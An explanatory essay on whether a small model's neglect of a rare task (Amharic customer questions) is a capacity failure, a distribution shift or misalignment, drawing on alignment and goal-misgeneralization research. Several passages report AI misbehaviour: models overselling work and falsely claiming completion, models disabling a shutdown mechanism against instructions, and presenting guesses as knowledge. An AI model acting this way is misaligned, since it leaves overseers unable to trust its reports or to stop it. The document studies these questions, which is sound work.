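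Training methods can change which tasks a model retains, even when its size stays the same. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, taught a model with 2 million parameters four simple tasks, such as addition and sorting digits, one after another. With standard training, the model lost the earlier tasks as it learned new ones. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks that the model had generated, it retained all four. The model was therefore large enough to retain all four tasks, and the standard training had caused the forgetting.

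Capacity can still limit what a small model learns. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, and it could not reach a low loss on English and Spanish at the same time. Once it was close to capacity, improving its Spanish made its English worse. Models of the same size that had trained on less text had more capacity left to learn Spanish without forgetting English.

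The evidence that larger models forget less is mixed. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that fine-tuning, or further training on a new task, substantially damaged earlier abilities at every model size tested. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that in one earlier study, the benefit of size disappeared with longer training. But these findings concern tasks learned one after another, whereas training on a mixture continues to include examples of the rare task.

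The *optimizer*, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how well a model learns rare tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a 160-million-parameter model on facts about more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Three optimizers all did well on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Muon did better than Adam, the usual choice, and Adam did better than SGD, a simpler method. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, also found that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words slowly and that Adam is less sensitive to this problem.

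Even the number of examples in each batch can affect what a model retains. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that a model with 7 billion parameters forgot new facts faster when it trained with smaller batches, so a fact had to appear more often for the model to retain it.

### What "capacity-driven" can mean

These experiments suggest a practical definition. A model's neglect of a task is capacity-driven if a larger model, trained on the same mixture by the same method, would have learned the task. The worked example meets this definition because a model with ten neurons learns B's first feature and a model with nine does not.

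But the nine-neuron model would also learn that feature if B's share rose from 1% to 5%, so the mixture is just as much a cause of the failure as the model's size. In other cases, a different optimizer or order of examples might be enough to prevent the failure. A "capacity-driven" failure therefore results from size, data mixture and training method together, and more capacity is one of the changes that would have helped. The model may still be large enough to do the task, which further training on B alone could show.

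The definition also has to allow for chance. If six of ten small models learn a task and all ten larger ones do, extra capacity has made success more likely, but we can't conclude that a particular small model failed because of its size. Comparing one small model that fails with one large model that succeeds gives even weaker evidence, since the difference may come from their random starting values.

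## Is the failure a distribution shift?

Whether a distribution shift has occurred depends on the data, not on what the model learned. In the example of English and Amharic questions, changing the mix raises the aggregate error but leaves the error on task B at 95%.

The term "distribution shift" therefore fits the rise in aggregate error better than it fits the failure on task B. Some researchers would still apply it to both, because a task that barely appears in training can be almost as unfamiliar to the model as a new one.

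### The standard kinds of shift

Researchers usually describe data as pairs of an input, x, and a correct output or *label*, y. In the example, x is a customer's question and y is the right answer. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution of x and y in training and their joint distribution in use. They proposed standard definitions because researchers were using different names for the same kind of shift, and the same name for different kinds.

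| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is | The right answer to each input | More questions arrive in Amharic |
| Label shift | How common each label is | The inputs that go with each label | A disease spreads, but its symptoms stay the same |
| Concept shift | The right answer to each input | How common each input is | The company shortens its refund period |
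| Subpopulation shift | Each task's share | The data within each task | Task B grows from 1% to 30% |

These kinds overlap. If task B's share grows, that is a subpopulation shift. It is also a covariate shift rather than a concept shift, because the right answer to any particular question stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would not call it a label shift, which they term "prior probability shift", because they reserve that category for problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. If B were a rare disease that a diagnostic model had neglected, a rise in its share would be a label shift.

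The classification also depends on whether the input reveals the task. Amharic text does, because the language has its own script. But suppose customers of two branches ask "What time do you close?" in the same words, and the branches close at different times. If one branch's share of the questions grows, its closing time becomes more likely to be the right answer, so the relation between input and label changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on language models and distribution shift, gives a real example: whether some historically charged words are toxic depends on who is writing, which the text may not show.

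*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying realistic shifts, uses "subpopulation shift" only when every test domain (here, task) also appears in training. When the test domains are absent from training, as with scans from a new hospital, it calls the problem *domain generalization*. However, *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) uses "subpopulation shift" for cases where the training and test subpopulations do not overlap at all. Task B would not qualify under that usage, because it appeared in training.

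### How the aggregate error changes

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, a study of deliberately mismatched training shares, write a model's test loss as the sum of each task's share of the test multiplied by the loss on that task. The same formula works for error rates. If the model and the questions within each task stay the same, only the shares can change the total:

change in aggregate error = sum over tasks of (new share − old share) × per-task error

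Suppose B grows from 1% to 30% of the questions:

- Task A contributes (0.70 − 0.99) × 0.02 = −0.0058.
- Task B contributes (0.30 − 0.01) × 0.95 = +0.2755.

The total is 26.97 percentage points, which raises the aggregate error from 2.93% to 29.9%. In a test of 10,000 questions, wrong answers on B increase from 95 to 2,850, while those on A fall from 198 to 140.

With two tasks, A's share falls by as much as B's rises, so the calculation simplifies to

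0.29 × (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.29 × 0.93 = 0.2697

The rise in aggregate error is the change in share multiplied by the gap between the two error rates. If either is zero, the aggregate error does not change. The rise can't be meaningfully split into, say, 60% from the shift and 40% from the neglect, because each has an effect only in combination with the other.

The second model from the earlier example, which gets 97% right on both tasks, has an aggregate error of 3% before and after the shift. The first model has the lower aggregate error only while B makes up less than about 1.08% of the questions, so a slight increase from 1% would reverse the ranking.

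Standard methods for diagnosing shift lead to a similar conclusion. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a formula that splits a change in average performance into the part due to changed inputs and the part due to changed outcomes for the same inputs. In the example, changed inputs account for all 26.97 points. But the paper's full method then searches for subgroups whose performance has dropped sharply, and neither A nor B would qualify, because the error on each has not changed.

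### What the model would have learned from the new mixture

A model may make more errors on new data because that data is harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so even a model trained in those regions might do worse there. To isolate the effect of a shift, Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test data fixed and comparing the original model with one trained on data like the test data.

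The model with nine neurons from the previous section shows what this comparison can reveal about neglect. Trained with B at 1%, it keeps nine features of A and none of B. Trained with B at 30%, the best nine features are six of A's and three of B's. The average losses are:

| | Tested with B at 1% | Tested with B at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with B at 1% | 0.121 | 0.567 |
| Trained with B at 30% | 0.155 | 0.193 |

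When B grows to 30% of the test, the original model's loss rises from 0.121 to 0.567. A model of the same size trained on the new mixture would have a loss of 0.193. By the standard of Koh and colleagues, the mismatch between training and use accounts for about 84% of the rise. The rest occurs because the new mixture is harder for any model with nine neurons.

This supports calling the rise an effect of distribution shift, even though limited capacity caused the neglect. But by the same standard, shift has no effect when B stays at 1%, because the training and test mixtures are identical, even though the model still knows nothing about B. And if a model of that size could not learn B from any training mixture, retraining would not help with B, and the shift would account for little or none of the rise.

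Capacity also affects how much a shift raises the loss. With 100 neurons instead of nine, the best model for the original mixture keeps 91 features of A and nine of B. The same change in B's share raises this model's loss only from 0.012 to 0.039.

The theory of covariate shift leads to a similar conclusion. A model class is *well specified* if it contains the true relation between inputs and labels, and *misspecified* otherwise, for instance because the models are too simple. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for a well-specified class, ordinary training still approaches the right answer as data accumulate, if the shift is not too extreme. Researchers understand the misspecified case much less well.

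Amos Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) illustrates the misspecified case with a straight line fitted to curved data. The line that fits best overall can fit poorly in the region where the test data lie. A line that fits that region well would fit much of the training data badly. A model flexible enough to follow the curve could fit both the test region and the rest of the training data well. The nine-neuron model has a similar tradeoff between A and B.

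*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that modern models have so many parameters that they are "approximately" well specified. That may be true for common tasks, but the thresholds found by Gu and colleagues suggest that a model can be large enough for most of its training data and still too small for the rare parts. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) proves, for a simplified kind of neural network, that the difference between error on shifted data and error on unshifted data is smaller in larger models.

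### The case for the label

A task far below the learning threshold can be almost unseen in practice. If a model of a given size learns nothing about B at a 1% share, it may do no better on B than if its developers had left B out of the training data. Most people would call the failure a distribution shift if B had been left out, so it seems arbitrary to reject the term when B's share is 1%. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that domain generalization cannot always be separated cleanly from subpopulation shift, since a test domain may appear in training "at a very low frequency".

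Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, put rare and unseen examples in the same category. Their method splits a rise in error into three parts:

1. More frequent hard examples, of a kind common in both training and use.
2. A changed relation between inputs and labels.
3. Poor performance on examples that were infrequent or absent in training.

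To separate the first part from the third, Cai and colleagues construct a *shared distribution* that gives the most weight to inputs common in both datasets. If an input has frequency p in training and q in use, its weight is proportional to pq / (p + q). When B grows from 1% to 30%, it makes up about 2.3% of the shared distribution, on which the model's error is 4.1%. The first part is 4.1 − 2.9 = 1.2 points, the second is zero, and the third is 29.9 − 4.1 = 25.8 points. The third part, which includes unseen examples, accounts for about 96% of the rise, although they warn that the division between the first and third parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

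Research on subpopulation shift also deals with groups about as rare as B. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. The smallest group made up 1.2% of the training data in a dataset of bird photographs, 0.9% in one of celebrity portraits and 0.7% in one of sentence pairs. One of the basic types of shift they define, *attribute imbalance*, occurs when some attribute is much rarer than others in the training data but not in the test data. If Amharic questions are rare in training but as common as English ones in use, they fit that description well.

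There is also a practical reason to call the failure a distribution shift. While B stays at 1%, failures on it add less than one percentage point to the aggregate error. Most of the damage in the example comes later, when use no longer matches training. The mismatch may also exist at launch, since developers often train on whatever text is available. For example, 30% of the company's customers might write in Amharic when only 1% of the training data is Amharic.

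Treating B as unseen has limits. Whether it is reasonable depends on the model's size, because a larger model could learn B from a 1% share but would usually have much less chance of learning it from no examples. Being unseen also doesn't explain a failure on its own, because it matters how much the model can carry over from what it did learn. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, then tested them on photographs of dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training. With standard training, accuracy was 84% when the training settings were similar to the test setting and 24% when they were very different.

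### The case against it

The developers could measure the error on B before any shift by setting aside some of the original data and sorting the questions by language. Even 100 Amharic questions would be enough, since chance would typically move the result by only a few percentage points. A difference between training and use cannot explain a failure that is just as severe without that difference. All three parts in Cai and colleagues' method are zero when the training and test data are identical.

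The goal of training for subpopulation shift can also be stated in terms of per-task error. Yang and colleagues define it as finding the model with the lowest average loss under the worst possible mixture of groups. A mixture's average loss can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, and the goal is equivalent to minimizing the loss on that group. For the model in the example, the worst mixture contains only B questions and gives an error of 95%, which is the error on B that the developers could have measured on the original mixture.

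The model is thus vulnerable to a change in shares because it neglects rare tasks. It can neglect them even if the shares never change, and the second model can go through the change without being vulnerable to it.

Some published figures do not make this distinction clear. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, standard classifiers identified toxic comments with an average accuracy of 92.2%, but only 56.0% on the worst group, where groups depend on the demographic identities a comment mentions. Koh and colleagues report the 36.2-point difference as a drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution performance. They treat the worst group as the test distribution, so the drop does not require the mix of comments to have changed over time. This is a reasonable way to measure how much damage a shift could do, but it does not establish that a shift occurred. If it did, every model with unequal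 performance across groups would have a distribution shift. The cause of the failure also differs from that in the example, because classifiers can learn to associate certain identities with toxicity, which is not the same as lacking capacity.

### If everything shifts, does the label explain anything?

A broader objection comes from a commenter on *my understanding of the alignment problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, who argued that everything in the real world undergoes distribution shift all the time, so the concept does little to narrow down what went wrong. The commenter compared using it as an explanation to explaining dangerous human behaviour by noting that people now live in different places from their ancestors. The move explains little of the danger, which comes from how people think.

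The thesis on language models calls the general definition of distribution shift too broad to be useful. Its extreme example is a task with two possible labels, where every label is reversed between training and use. Formally, only the distribution has changed, but a model that did well on the original labels would necessarily do badly on the reversed ones.

The post's author replied that misbehaviour in use usually has one of two explanations. Either the model already behaved that way in training and nobody recognized the behaviour as bad, which the author calls *evaluation breakdown*, or training did not include similar enough situations. The author was thinking of behaviour more harmful than wrong answers to customers, but the distinction also applies to neglect. With it, the author answers the objection to the concept, since some failures do not count as distribution shift. B's failure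 is one of these, because the model was already failing at B in training. The commenter pointed out that if catastrophes never happen in training, this definition still makes every catastrophe in use a distribution shift.

Narrower terms avoid much of the objection because people can check claims that use them. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) describes almost all real shifts as unknown mixtures of covariate, label and concept shift, and *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that concept shift contributed most to performance loss across a wide range of real datasets. For example, a new office in Addis Ababa might bring new refund rules as well as more questions in Amharic. But if only the shares have changed, the aggregate error with B at 30% has to be 29.9%, apart from chance variation. If the company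 measures 32% on a large test, something else has changed too. For example, the error on English questions may have risen from 2% to 5%.

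## Is the failure misalignment?

Researchers use "misalignment" in at least four ways. A model that answers 98% of English questions and 5% of Amharic ones correctly is misaligned under some of these definitions but not others.

| What counts as misalignment | Is the neglect of task B misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Any gap between a model's behaviour and what its designers want | Yes |
| A training objective that differs from what the designers want | Yes, if the designers give B more weight than the loss does |
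| A learned goal other than the intended one | Only if the model competently does something else on B |
| A knowing violation of what people intend | No, if the model does not register that it is failing |

### Any unwanted behaviour

The broadest definition depends only on what a system does. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a system *impact aligned* if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic. The company wants correct answers in Amharic, and a customer who misses a refund deadline because of a wrong answer could reasonably complain. The model is therefore not impact aligned, whatever the cause of its errors.

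*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also judges models by their behaviour. Its author worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. The author calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense", but concedes that many of the examples could be capability problems to some extent. Neglect of B is a less clear case, because the behaviours in the post mostly make work look better than it is, whereas a wrong answer in Amharic may just be a mistake.

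Research on text generation uses "misalignment" for a gap that is easier to measure. A language model assigns a likelihood to each possible output, and a separate procedure uses the likelihoods to choose what to write. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) calls a model misaligned when the outputs it rates as likely are not the ones that are useful for the task. In its hypothetical example, a model trained before Joe Biden took office is asked for the shortest name of a US president and rates "John" far above the correct answer, "Joe". On task B, a model that rates all twenty possible answers about equally is misaligned in this sense, because its likelihoods don't help to pick out the right one.

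Josifoski and colleagues identify three main sources of misalignment. One is distribution shift, so in their taxonomy it is not an alternative to misalignment. Another is *training imperfections*, which arise because developers train on a substitute for what they want, with limited data and approximate methods. The third is *utility drift*, which happens when people change what they count as a good output. Neglect of B fits best under training imperfections, although Josifoski and colleagues don't mention limited capacity there. If B's share of the questions then rises from 1% to 30%, distribution shift becomes a second source of misalignment.

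The obvious objection to such broad definitions is that they count every error as misalignment. The model's 198 wrong answers in English would qualify, and so would an ordinary spelling checker's errors. Josifoski and colleagues themselves expect training imperfections to affect every machine learning task. If the term applies to all models, developers can't use it to decide which ones to worry about.

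One reply is that misalignment can be a matter of degree, and an error rate of 95% is a much larger gap than one of 2%. Another is that a broad term can be the first step in a diagnosis. Hubinger argues that a system will be impact aligned if it meets three conditions:

- *Outer alignment*: the training objective captures what people want.
- *Objective robustness*: the goal that the system appears to pursue agrees with the training objective.
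- *Capability robustness*: the system pursues that goal effectively, even in new situations.

If the three conditions together guarantee impact alignment, a system that is not impact aligned must fail at least one of them. The broad verdict on B therefore limits the possibilities, but it does not show which condition the model fails.

### A loss with the wrong weights

*Outer misalignment* is a difference between the training objective and what the designers want. If the designers consider B worth more than its 1% share of the training loss, the loss gives B too little weight.

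The nine-neuron model from the earlier sections shows when this matters. It keeps A's ninth feature, with a strength of 1/81, instead of B's first, with a strength of 1. If the designers give B a weight of w, they would prefer the model to keep B's first feature whenever

w × 1 > (1 − w) × 1/81

This holds when w is greater than 1/82, or about 1.2%. Designers who give B even slightly more weight than it has in the loss would therefore want a different model of the same size.

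The designers might not notice the problem if they trained a larger model. Suppose they value the two tasks equally. The table compares the best model for the 99:1 mixture with the best model for an equal mixture, scoring both with equal weights on the two tasks.

| Neurons | Loss after training at 99:1 | Loss after training at 50:50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.875 | 0.201 | 0.674 |
| 100 | 0.058 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
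| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The wrong weights leave B unlearned in a model with nine neurons, but they make almost no difference in one with 1,000, which has room for nearly all of both tasks. In general, a model that achieves the lowest possible loss on every task also achieves the lowest weighted average, whatever positive weights the designers choose. The mismatch remains, though, and if the company later trained a smaller model on the same mixture to save money, that model would neglect B.

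Researchers disagree about whether a hidden mismatch still counts as outer misalignment. Hubinger calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is aligned. He explains that such a model has the lowest possible loss on every example it ever encounters. It would answer the Amharic questions correctly, so the 99:1 loss could pass this test. The definition excludes the limited capacity that causes the neglect.

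A commenter on the post *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* instead defines outer alignment by whether outcomes would be good enough if a particular system maximized its reward as well as it could. The best a nine-neuron model can do on the 99:1 loss is to ignore B, so the loss is outer misaligned for that model. The same loss may be good enough for a model with 1,000 neurons. This definition suits the example better because customers will use the model the company has, not an ideal one.

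Greater capability can also expose a mismatch. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a robot designed to beat someone at chess. A weak robot just looks for good moves, but a strong one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. The commenter's own point was that an objective does not have to be safe for arbitrarily powerful systems.

It is also unclear whether the mix of training data is part of the objective. The loss on each example always favours the right answer, in Amharic as well as English, but the proportions of examples in the data are wrong. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends specifying which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the rest of the training process. If the mix belongs to the rest of the training process, the objective is fine and the company has a data problem.

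The division is rather arbitrary in this case. Counting every Amharic example twice in the loss has the same effect on the total as including each one twice in the data, so it would be odd to call only the first change a correction to the objective. The data mixture sets the weights in the loss, so it makes sense to treat it as part of the objective.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying alignment failures by cause. Outer failures come mainly from incorrect rewards in training, and inner failures come mainly from a model's inductive biases, the tendencies that affect how it generalizes from training. Neither description fits B very well, because no training example rewarded a wrong answer and the model fails on familiar kinds of questions as well as new ones.

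Whether the failure is misalignment also depends on what the designers value. Suppose the company cares equally about every question and expects 1% of them to be in Amharic. The loss then has the right weights, and ignoring B is the best use of a very small model's capacity. The designers may still wish the model could do B, but the failure is not due to a wrong objective.

### How researchers separated capability from goals

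The remaining two definitions come from work that distinguishes what a system is able to do from what it is trying to do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, he called this *intent alignment*. It concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. A human assistant who does their best but misunderstands an instruction is still aligned, and learning more would make them more useful without making them more aligned. By this standard, a model's poor Amharic is not in itself misalignment.

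Vladimir Mikulik's note *2-D Robustness* applied a similar distinction to systems in new situations in August 2019. It came out of work on models that learn to pursue objectives of their own during training. Such a model might break when its situation changes, or it might competently pursue an objective its designers did not choose. Mikulik connected these outcomes to Christiano's benign and malign failures. He argued that robustness has two dimensions, capability and alignment, and that more capability is not always better, because if a system has the wrong objective, its designers may prefer it to become completely confused. But he acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure the two dimensions separately.

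In November 2020, Hubinger gave the three conditions above and a narrow definition of *inner alignment*, which applies only to a model that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective. Such a model is inner aligned if that objective agrees with the one its developers trained it on. If the company's model answers questions without any such search, the term does not apply to it.

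An opinion written for the Alignment Newsletter, posted as a comment on *clarifying inner alignment terminology*, also questioned whether capability robustness and objective robustness are clearly separate, because it predicted that performance would improve smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity. Neglect of B partly supports this doubt, because adding capacity can fix a failure that comes from the objective's weights.

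Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues then formalized the distinction. An early version of their work from 2021 used the term "objective robustness failure", but the 2022 version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the now-standard term "goal misgeneralization". They argue that in reinforcement learning, a system's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how its environment works, while its goals correspond to the rewards it acts to obtain.

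Their test compares two explanations of a system's behaviour after a change in its environment. One is that the system is an "agent" that acts to maximize some reward. The other is that it is a "device" that follows a rule without optimizing anything. If τ is the sequence of states and actions, the system has misgeneralized its goal when it earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

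The condition is that the behaviour is more probable if the system is pursuing a goal than if it is not. Random answers to Amharic questions would not meet it, because a goal does not help explain them. Langosco and colleagues also warn that capability failures and goal failures are difficult to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers. The company's model learns in much the same way.

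*Goal Misgeneralization*, also from 2022, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning and added the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. If it isn't, the failure is one of capability, even if the system is also pursuing something else.

### A different goal on task B

The third definition requires showing that the model can do B but does something else. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally calls a model capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. They might tune it by changing the prompt or by training it further on a small amount of data.

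Suppose the model responds to every Amharic question by translating it accurately into English instead of answering it. It is doing a recognizable task well, but not the one the company wanted. If a few hundred examples are enough to make it answer in Amharic, it also has the required capability, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal other than the intended one. If it needs almost as many examples as an untrained model, the failure is still one of capability. A model that picks answers at random, by contrast, is not doing any other task well.

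*What is inner alignment?*, which explains the concept in machine learning terms, gives a similar example. A language model learns to play new board games from descriptions of their rules. If someone then describes a game in an unfamiliar way, such as in a different language, the model might misunderstand how to win. It could plan its moves very well and still lose because it is planning for the wrong result. The company's model might likewise misread an Amharic question about returning a product as one about replacing it, and give excellent instructions for a replacement.

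The requirement for competence prevents a kind of circular reasoning. In a discussion of *2-D Robustness*, a commenter points out that an observer who assumes an imperfect planner is perfect will infer a goal that the planner does not have. If we assumed the model was a perfect planner, its scores would show that it aims to answer English questions correctly and to guess the answers to Amharic ones. Any error would then be evidence of a different goal, so no error could count as a capability failure.

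B was part of training, so its neglect would not fit the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which come from models that behave well in training and badly afterwards. But the paper's general condition for misgeneralization is that two versions of a model both perform well on the training data and then differ on the test data. The neglect of B can meet this condition if performance is measured by aggregate score. In the nine-neuron model, swapping A's ninth feature for B's first barely changes the training loss, but it cuts the loss from 0.875 to 0.381 when the two tasks have equal weight. The two versions look almost equally good in training unless someone measures the tasks separately.

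### Knowing violations and mistakes

Shah and colleagues use the narrowest of the four definitions to separate misalignment from mistakes, based on what information the model has. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post about investigating why models misbehave, adopts the same distinction. If nothing in the model indicates that its Amharic answers are wrong, its failure on B is a mistake by this definition.

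Bad answers alone don't show what the model knew. *Model Incrimination* (2026), a study of how to establish whether a model has bad intentions, notes that confusion can also lead to worrying actions. The post on warning shots lists ten cases in which investigators found a benign explanation for behaviour that looked alarming. In one, models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. They were apparently confused about which instruction had priority, and they stopped disabling the mechanism once the researchers clarified the priority.

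"Knowing" is also less clear for a language model than for a person. A model that gives each of the twenty possible answers a 5% likelihood in a sense represents that any answer it chooses will probably be wrong. If it states one of them as fact, there may be two failures. It lacks the ability to answer, which is a mistake, and it presents a guess as knowledge. The second resembles an example of misalignment from Shah and colleagues, in which a system gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong.

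But the information that the answer is a guess may not affect how the model phrases its response. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a model drives an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. "The model knew" would then be only partly true. To accuse its model of concealing guesses, the company would need evidence that the two parts are connected, such as the model admitting uncertainty in English but consistently hiding it in Amharic.

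Shah and colleagues interpret "knowing" broadly enough to include a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good and that its developers are wrong about it. Even this interpretation does not obviously cover B, because training left the model with almost no information about how to answer Amharic-speaking customers, not with a mistaken belief that they should get wrong answers.

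### Harm without a coherent goal

If misalignment is defined narrowly, as requiring a coherent goal or a deliberate violation, developers may excuse harmful behaviour that involves neither. Redwood Research's post gives an example. Its author suspects that the models oversell their work because of a jumble of learned habits that did well in training, rather than a single plan. The author still considers the problem serious, and would call a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest.

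There is also some evidence that the models had relevant information. When the author asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it had not. This does not show that the model knew about the omission when it claimed to have finished, and the author leaves that question open.

Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that their definition need not require a coherent goal, since Shah and colleagues count even instinctive biases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations, so a general tendency to make work look finished could qualify. But the post says it is unclear whether this tendency is misalignment or a lack of capability, and that the question may have no definite answer in a single case. It suggests looking for patterns, such as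 whether the behaviour becomes more common under less oversight.

These replies work better for overselling than for the neglect of B. The Redwood post argues that models oversell mainly because training rewarded it, since graders can't easily detect exaggeration in work that is hard to check. The company's training gave the model very little reward for right answers in Amharic, but it never rewarded wrong ones. A tendency to exaggerate could also spread to new tasks, whereas an inability to answer Amharic questions has no obvious equivalent in English.

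The neglect of B can still cause harm, and the company may still be at fault, even if the neglect is classed as a mistake. Shah and colleagues list mistakes as a separate category of risk, though they expect ordinary safety engineering to reduce it. A customer who receives the wrong medical or legal information suffers the same harm regardless of what the model knew. The narrow definition applies only to the model, so it doesn't settle whether the developers were careless to release it.

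### Models too weak to be aligned or misaligned

A model may also be too limited for the question to make sense. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* raises the argument that there is no alignment without capabilities, because a sufficiently simple model can't know what anyone wants. Christiano similarly conceded that, under his own definition, it may not be meaningful to ask whether an assistant is aligned if it can't recognize or communicate with its operator.

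The nine-neuron model keeps no feature of task B, so it can't distinguish one B input from another. Nothing in it represents what the designers want on B, so it can't be trying or refusing to do it.

The commenter still thinks some failures are clearly failures of capability, and gives the example of robots that plan by searching for actions with a high reward. In a new setting, such a robot may do badly because its search can't find a good plan, even though its programmers have given it the correct reward function. The robot has the right goal but can't achieve it, whereas the nine-neuron model lacks both the right goal and the ability to do B.

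It is reasonable to call the model "neither aligned nor misaligned" under definitions that depend on goals or knowledge, but only on task B. The same model may be capable enough on task A for people to ask what it is trying to do there. People can also still criticize the training objective, because the 99:1 loss can differ from what the designers want even if the model is far too simple to have goals.

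The boundary is also gradual. A ten-neuron model captures most of B's signal, and larger models capture more. No number of features marks the point at which a model represents B well enough to be aligned or misaligned on it. A language model that recognizes Amharic, understands half of a question and then guesses is somewhere in between. Testing whether it can quickly learn to answer correctly would be more informative than its score of 5%.

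## When does neglect of rare situations look like pursuit of the wrong goal?

A model that has neglected a rare task may guess when given that task. It may instead competently do whatever works on the common tasks, and then it looks as if it is pursuing the wrong goal. This second kind of failure can count as misalignment, because the model acts on a goal its designers did not intend, and also as distribution shift, because the damage grows when the rare situations become common.

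*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies this combination mathematically and in simple computer games. Its main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well as one that learns to go to the cheese.

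### True goals, proxy goals and distinguishing levels

Each maze, with its own walls, starting point and cheese position, is a *level*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the mouse's policy is a neural network. The *true goal* is the reward the designers intend, here 1 for reaching the cheese. A *proxy goal* is a different reward that favours similar behaviour in most training levels but very different behaviour in some other levels. Reaching the corner is a proxy goal, although the training program never gives a reward for it.

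If the cheese is in the corner, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level does not reward seeking cheese over seeking corners. A *distinguishing level* is one where some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, C. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can run straight to the corner and stay there.

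Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of *deployment*, the period when people use the trained system. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where α is close to zero and β is close to one. If α is above zero, the change from training to deployment is a subpopulation shift.

### Why a nearly perfect policy can have the wrong goal

Training rarely finds the best possible policy. Let ε be the shortfall that remains, so that training may end with any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Theorem 1 of the paper covers the case where α is no larger than ε. At least one policy then has all of these properties:

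- Its average reward in training is within ε of the best possible.
- It is a perfect policy for the proxy goal in deployment.
- Its average true reward in deployment is more than β × C below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that follows the proxy goal everywhere. This policy loses no reward on ordinary levels and at most 1, the whole reward, on a distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up only a share α of training, so the average loss is at most α, which is within the permitted ε.

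Suppose α is 0.5% and ε is 1%. Of 10,000 training levels, 9,950 have the cheese in the corner and 50 have it elsewhere. If the mouse always goes to the corner and never meets the cheese by accident, it scores 0.995 on average. The best possible score is 1, so its loss is 0.005, half of ε. If β is 90%, the same mouse scores 0.1 in deployment, so its loss is 0.9. The loss grows by a factor of β/α, which is 180 here.

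Another mouse might head for the cheese in every level but get stuck 0.5% of the time. It would also score 0.995 in training, and the same in deployment. The average training score does not distinguish a mouse with the wrong goal from a slightly clumsy one with the right goal.

Raising α above ε rules out the mouse that ignores the cheese completely, but it doesn't guarantee that the mouse finds the cheese in every distinguishing level. With α at 2% and ε at 1%, a mouse that finds the cheese in half of those levels loses 0.01 on average, which is still acceptable.

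### Training against the worst mixture

*Regret* is the difference between the reward a policy earns in a level and the most that any policy could earn there. The mouse that always goes to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it is elsewhere. The clumsy mouse has a regret of 0.005 everywhere. Their average regret in training is the same, but the corner mouse's worst regret is 200 times the clumsy mouse's.

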